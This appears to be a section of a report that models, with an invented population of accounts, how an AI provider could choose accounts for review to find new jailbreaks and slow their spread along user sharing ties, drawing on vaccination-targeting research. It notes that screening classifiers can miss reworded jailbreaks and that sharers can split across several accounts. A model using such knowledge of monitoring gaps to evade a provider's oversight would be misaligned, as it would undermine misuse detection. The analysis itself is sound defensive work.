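This comparison reuses the invented population of 10,000, now treated as accounts, to show what a provider achieves with 200 deep reviews under different selection rules. Of these accounts, 9,500 have 2 sharing ties each and 500 hubs have 40 each. Anyone who has a jailbreak passes it along each tie with probability 0.1. Every figure in this comparison is illustrative, since nobody has published the corresponding figures for a real provider.

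Suppose 50 accounts are using a new jailbreak that spread through ties. An account newly reached through a tie is a hub about 51% of the time, so about 26 of the 50 are hubs. Automatic screening flags 40 of the 50, along with 160 accounts that are not using the jailbreak. Reviewing all 200 flagged accounts would use up the whole budget, and one review in five would find an account using the jailbreak.

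### What the provider has to know

The random rule requires only a list of accounts. Reviewing flagged accounts requires only screening results, which the provider already has. The highest-degree rule requires a count of ties for all 10,000 accounts.

Under the acquaintance rule, the provider has to draw about 212 accounts at random and find one contact of each to get 200 different contacts, because some contacts come up twice. According to the equations of Cohen and colleagues, 97 or 98 of the 200 would be hubs. Holme and Litvak avoid most of the extra draws by asking the same person for another name when the first contact has already been vaccinated, and an AI provider could do the same.

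Backward tracing requires confirmed cases and a way to identify who supplied each one. About 98% of cases come from a hub. Because the same hubs recur, reaching 200 different sources would take about 250 confirmed cases if each came from a separate outbreak, and more if the cases came from only a few outbreaks. About 194 of the 200 sources would be hubs.

A single jailbreak with 50 users can't supply that many. When each round of sharing reaches about twice as many people as the last, roughly half of the users have only just received the jailbreak and haven't passed it on. Of the rest, about a dozen hubs did nearly all of the sharing. The figures for backward tracing below therefore apply to a provider with a long record of earlier cases.

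### Cutting the spread

Assume first that a review completely stops a user from passing jailbreaks on. Before any reviews, hubs supply 20 of the onward ties in the formula for R and everyone else supplies 0.487. If a share h of the hubs and a share a of the other accounts can still share, then

R = 0.1 × (20h + 0.487a).

Under the random rule, h and a are both 0.98, and R falls from 2.05 to 2.01. Under the highest-degree rule, h is 0.6 and a is 1, so R falls to 1.25. Under the acquaintance rule, this formula gives an R of 1.66. The full 2003 equations, which account for hubs being harder to find when they are surrounded by other hubs, give 1.67.

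| Rule | Hubs among the 200 | R if review stops all sharing | R if review stops half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 2.01 | 2.03 |
| Flagged accounts | 28 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| Acquaintance | 97 | 1.67 | 1.86 |
| Backward tracing | 194 | 1.27 | 1.66 |
| Highest-degree | 200 | 1.25 | 1.65 |

None of the five rules brings R below 1, which would require reviewing 262 hubs even with a complete map. These values of R apply to the next jailbreak, because a review can't undo sharing that has already happened. Reviewing flagged accounts lowers R slightly more than reviewing random ones, because hubs are more likely to have received the jailbreak and therefore to have been flagged for using it.

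Backward tracing needs no map of the network and does nearly as well as the highest-degree rule, but only because this population has such large hubs. When Juul and Strogatz simulated a network where people had similar numbers of ties, tracing worked better the less weight it gave to the source of each case.

An account review cannot realistically stop all sharing. Ball and Sirl describe an imperfect vaccine with two numbers: how easily a vaccinated person catches the disease and how much that person passes it on. Their "leaky" vaccine changes only the first. An account review would mainly change the second, since a reviewed user can still receive jailbreaks in a chat group but may forward fewer of them.

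If reviews stop half of the sharing, each fall in R is half as large, as the last column shows, and the order of the rules stays the same. Because R is an average, it is the same whether half of the reviewed users stop completely or all of them share half as much. Stopping half of the sharing by the 200 best-connected accounts lowers R about as much as stopping all of it by 200 random contacts, so having a map makes up for the weaker intervention.

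Even reviewing all 500 hubs may not be enough. If each review stops a fraction e of a hub's sharing, R falls to 1 when

0.1 × (20 × (1 − e) + 0.487) = 1,

which gives e ≈ 0.52. If reviews stop less than about 52% of the sharing, the jailbreak can keep spreading however many hubs the provider reviews. If they stop 75%, the provider has to review about 350 hubs.

Reaching 52% would be difficult with the measures providers have, because a suspended user can still forward text. OpenAI has a milder option because it trained GPT-6 Astra to respond more conservatively to users flagged as potentially high-risk. That makes it harder for a hub to test prompts, but it doesn't stop anyone from forwarding them.

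The budget in this example is also generous. Two hundred reviews cover 2% of the accounts, while the hypothetical provider with 100 reviewers covered about 0.03% in a year. At that rate, only three of the 10,000 accounts would be reviewed, and R would fall by only about 0.01 even if all three were hubs. With so few reviews, no selection rule would noticeably slow the spread unless a very small number of accounts did most of the sharing.

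### Discovering a new jailbreak

Discovery is a more realistic aim, because a provider needs to see a jailbreak only once to start work on a patch. If a share q of the accounts it reviews are using the jailbreak, the chance of meeting it at least once in m reviews is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

Under the random rule, q is 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5%, and 200 reviews have a 63% chance of including at least one account that is using the jailbreak. Raising q to 2% would increase that chance to 98%. In this population the acquaintance rule raises q slightly above 2%, because hubs are nearly half of the accounts it selects and about 5% of hubs are using the jailbreak.

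| Rule | Share using the jailbreak (q) | Chance in 20 reviews | Chance in 200 reviews | Non-users among the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5% | 10% | 63% | 199 |
| Acquaintance | 2.6% | 41% | 99.5% | 195 |
| Backward tracing | 5.0% | 64% | over 99.9% | 190 |
| Highest-degree | 5.1% | 65% | over 99.9% | 190 |
| Flagged accounts | 20% | 99% | over 99.9% | 160 |

Following flags works far better than following ties here. Reviewing 20 flagged accounts gives about a 99% chance of finding the jailbreak, whereas the acquaintance rule needs about 173 reviews for the same chance. A provider that stopped once it found the jailbreak would first read an average of 4 accounts that weren't using it if it followed flags, 37 if it followed the acquaintance rule and 199 if it chose at random.

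The formula assumes that reviewers recognise the jailbreak when they see it. Missing it half the time would in effect halve q under every rule.

Flags lose their advantage when screening doesn't detect the jailbreak, and a new jailbreak may work because the classifiers miss it. The flagged accounts would then have been flagged for other reasons. If they were no more likely than others to use the jailbreak, reviewing all 200 would give the same 63% chance as the random rule, while the acquaintance rule would still give 99.5%. In this example, the acquaintance rule beats flags whenever screening catches fewer than about one in ten of the jailbreak's users.

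Screening can depend heavily on recognising known material, as figures from another kind of enforcement show. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. These figures don't show how many new images the classifier missed, and jailbreaks are easier to reword than images are to replace. But a provider that mostly finds material it has seen before has a reason to choose some accounts for review without relying on flags.

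The formula also leaves out timing. *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks* (Herrera, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) simulated health officials watching 1% of the people in each of three networks, and measured how much sooner 1% of the watched group was infected than 1% of everyone. When the officials watched the best-connected people and R was 3, the lead was 35 days among users of free Wi-Fi in Montreal, 27 days on an artificial network with large hubs, and 2.5 days among Venezuelan engineering students, who had similar numbers of classmates. With an R of 5, those leads fell to about 18 days, 15 days and less than one day.

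Random contacts gave a shorter warning on the first two networks, but its length varied less with R. A provider that didn't know how fast a jailbreak was spreading might reasonably prefer this steadier warning. Among the students, random contacts gave almost no warning.

Herrera and colleagues also derive a formula for the lead early in an outbreak, based on how much better connected the watched group is than the population and how fast the outbreak grows. In the invented population, accounts selected by the acquaintance rule have 20.5 ties on average, 5.3 times the overall mean of 3.9. Jailbreak use in that group therefore runs about 2.4 doublings ahead, since 2^2.4 ≈ 5.3. That would be 17 days for a jailbreak whose users double every week, but less than three days for one whose users double every day.

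If some people mostly send jailbreaks and others mostly receive them, the best contact to choose also depends on the provider's aim. *The role of directionality, heterogeneity and correlations in epidemic risk and spread* (2020) analyses the friendship paradox for one-way ties. The person who infected a given case tends to infect many others, while a person infected by that case tends to have many possible sources of infection. A provider that wants to cut spread should therefore look for the account that supplied a randomly chosen user. If it wants to see new jailbreaks early, it should look for an account that the user supplies, because that account probably receives prompts from many other people.

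Reviewing a tiny share of accounts can be enough to discover a jailbreak, though not to cut its spread. Suppose a provider has 1.2 billion weekly users, as OpenAI does, 10,000 of them have a jailbreak, and the provider does 400,000 reviews a year, or about 33,000 a month. Random reviews would have about a 24% chance of finding the jailbreak in a month. If the acquaintance rule multiplied q by 5.3, as it does in the invented population, the chance would be about 77%. Real users surely don't have the same pattern of ties, but the gain could be worthwhile even with much smaller hubs.

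### Stopping misuse by the reviewed accounts

Many people who use a jailbreak do nothing harmful with it. Suppose that 10 of the 50 users of this jailbreak use it for serious misuse such as fraud, and that whether they do so is unrelated to how many ties they have. The expected number of violators among 200 reviewed accounts is then 0.2 under the random rule, 1.1 under the acquaintance rule, 2.0 under backward tracing, 2.1 under the highest-degree rule and 8 if the provider reviews flagged accounts.

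For each violator it finds, the provider reads about 24 other accounts when it follows flags, 96 under the highest-degree rule, 189 under the acquaintance rule and 999 under the random rule. Following flags would probably do even better in practice, because fraud gives the classifiers more to detect than the jailbreak alone.

The rules based on ties beat random choice here only because the violators needed a jailbreak that spreads along ties. If 10 people were misusing the model without a jailbreak, and had no more ties than anyone else, 200 reviews would find 0.2 of them on average under any of these rules. Tracing a confirmed fraudster's prompt back to its supplier does not help much either, since the supplier is probably not a fraudster.

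### Changing one assumption at a time

In the examples so far, every jailbreak has spread through ties that the provider can see. Suppose instead that 40 of the 50 users copied the jailbreak from a public page, and that these 40 have no more ties than anyone else. The chance of discovery in 200 reviews stays at 63% under the random rule, but falls to 84% under the acquaintance rule and 94% under the highest-degree rule. The rules rank in the same order, although the provider could instead find the jailbreak by reading the page.

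The next table shows how other changes would affect R, assuming again that each review stops all of an account's sharing.

| Change to the example | Random | Acquaintance | Highest-degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.01 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Half of the ties are invisible | 2.01 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Visible ties have nothing to do with sharing | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| The visible hubs hardly share jailbreaks | 2.01 | 2.03 | 2.05 |
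| Each hub splits its ties among four accounts | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.85 |

Hiding half of the ties at random makes little difference. A hub still shows about 20 ties and everyone else shows at most two, so the highest-degree rule still selects the hubs. A visible tie is also as likely as before to lead to a hub. Under the acquaintance rule, however, the provider has to draw about 280 accounts instead of 212, because nearly a quarter of the accounts drawn have no visible contact.

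Missing ties would cause more errors in real networks, where many accounts fall between the two extremes and could easily end up in the wrong order. The incomplete maps on which Rosenblatt and colleagues found that the acquaintance rule performed better were missing people as well as ties.

Using the wrong kind of tie is more damaging. Suppose the provider links accounts that belong to the same workspace, but colleagues are no more likely than strangers to exchange jailbreaks. The best-connected accounts in the workspace data then exchange jailbreaks no more than other accounts do, so following ties is no better than choosing at random. Flagged accounts, with an R of 1.94, are then the best choice in the table's original comparison, unless the provider has enough confirmed cases for backward tracing.

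The fourth row reverses the ranking. The network of visible ties has the same shape as the sharing network, but its 500 hubs each have only two sharing ties. They might be accounts in large companies whose employees know that the security team can read their conversations. The highest-degree rule uses every review on these accounts and reduces R by only 0.001. The acquaintance rule uses about half of its reviews on them. Random choice does best because it doesn't favour these accounts and reaches some hubs of the sharing network by chance.

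Splitting hubs among several accounts preserves the ranking but removes most of the benefit. The figures in the last row assume that a user whose account is reviewed doesn't move those ties to another account. If hubs continue through their other three accounts, R stays at about 2.05 under every rule.

Real operators can have far more than four accounts. Anthropic found that one service reselling access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so 200 reviews would have covered less than 1% of them.

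A provider can recover much of the loss by grouping accounts before it counts ties. Anthropic noticed that accounts it linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek shared payment methods and had coordinated timing. If similar evidence let a provider cover all four of a hub's accounts with one review and act on them together, the highest-degree rule would again reduce R to 1.25.

### Dividing the budget

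No single rule is best for every aim, so a provider might divide its 200 reviews, for example among 140 flagged accounts, 40 chosen by the acquaintance rule and 20 chosen at random. The random reviews are mainly a check on the other two methods.

Compared with spending all 200 reviews on flagged accounts, this split finds about 29 users of the known jailbreak instead of 40, and about 6 violators instead of 8. But the chance of finding an equally common jailbreak that screening misses rises from 63% to 85%. The split would be worthwhile if patching that jailbreak prevented more misuse than the two additional missed violators cause.

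Moving another 40 reviews from flagged accounts to contacts would raise the chance from 85% to 94%, but lose about another seven users and more than one violator. The gain is 9 percentage points, compared with 22 from the first 40 reviews. A provider should stop moving reviews to contacts when the next one would be worth more on a flagged account. Holme and Litvak use a similar rule to find the best size for a vaccination campaign, which expands until the benefit of one more dose no longer covers the cost of the dose and of choosing who gets it.

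Sometimes that point comes before the first review, so the acquaintance share should be zero. This happens if the provider wants only to stop misuse by the accounts it reviews, because flags find violators much more efficiently. It also happens if screening already catches a reasonable share of the users of new jailbreaks (more than about one in ten in this example).

A provider that can easily count everyone's sharing ties should use the highest-degree rule instead. A provider should use neither rule if it can see only ties unrelated to sharing, or if its users all have similar numbers of ties. Choosing contacts would then save too little to justify reading people's conversations because of whom they know.

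Finding contacts may also take too many draws. Everyone in the invented population has at least two ties, but if only one real account in 1,000 had any, finding 40 contacts would take about 40,000 draws.

### A trial on stored records

A provider could test the acquaintance rule without anyone reading more conversations. It would choose two equal-sized groups of accounts, one at random and the other from the contacts of randomly drawn accounts. It would then automatically search both groups' stored records for jailbreaks it had already confirmed, and compare when each jailbreak first appeared in each group. Christakis and Fowler made much the same comparison with flu, and Garcia-Herranz and colleagues made it with hashtags.

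The provider should draw both groups from accounts with at least one known sharing tie. Otherwise the contacts might be ahead only because they belong to the small minority of users who exchange prompts. The provider should also draw the starting accounts separately from the random group and count any account selected for both groups once in each, which avoids a bias in the Harvard study.

The ties between accounts must come from activity before the jailbreak appeared. If the provider linked two accounts because both had used the jailbreak, the contact group would automatically contain its users and would seem to give excellent early warning whether or not it did. The search must also catch reworded versions of a jailbreak, or it will date some jailbreaks too late.

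A third group would help separate the effect of ties from the effect of heavy use, a problem that also arose with the Twitter data. The provider could add randomly chosen accounts that send as many messages as the contacts do. If this group were as early as the contacts, the provider could watch busy accounts and ignore ties.

The groups have to be large enough for the jailbreaks to appear in them. If one account in 1,000 in the pool uses a jailbreak, a random group of 5,000 would contain five such accounts on average. Rarer jailbreaks might appear in neither group, and those couldn't be used to tell which group was earlier.

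One jailbreak would be weak evidence, because a single account could decide by chance which group came first. If contacts were 5.3 times as likely to be using each new jailbreak, as in the invented population, the contact group would come first about 84% of the time. With 20 jailbreaks, the provider could require the contact group to come first for at least 15. That would happen about 2% of the time if the groups were equally early, and about 91% of the time if contacts had the 5.3-fold advantage. The provider would need more jailbreaks if the advantage were smaller or if the jailbreaks all circulated among the same few people.

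The provider should also record when automatic screening first flagged each jailbreak. Contacts might start using a jailbreak two weeks before random accounts do but a week after screening first flagged it, in which case reviewing them would not have revealed it any sooner. The most useful result would be the number of jailbreaks that appeared among contacts before screening had flagged any account for using them.
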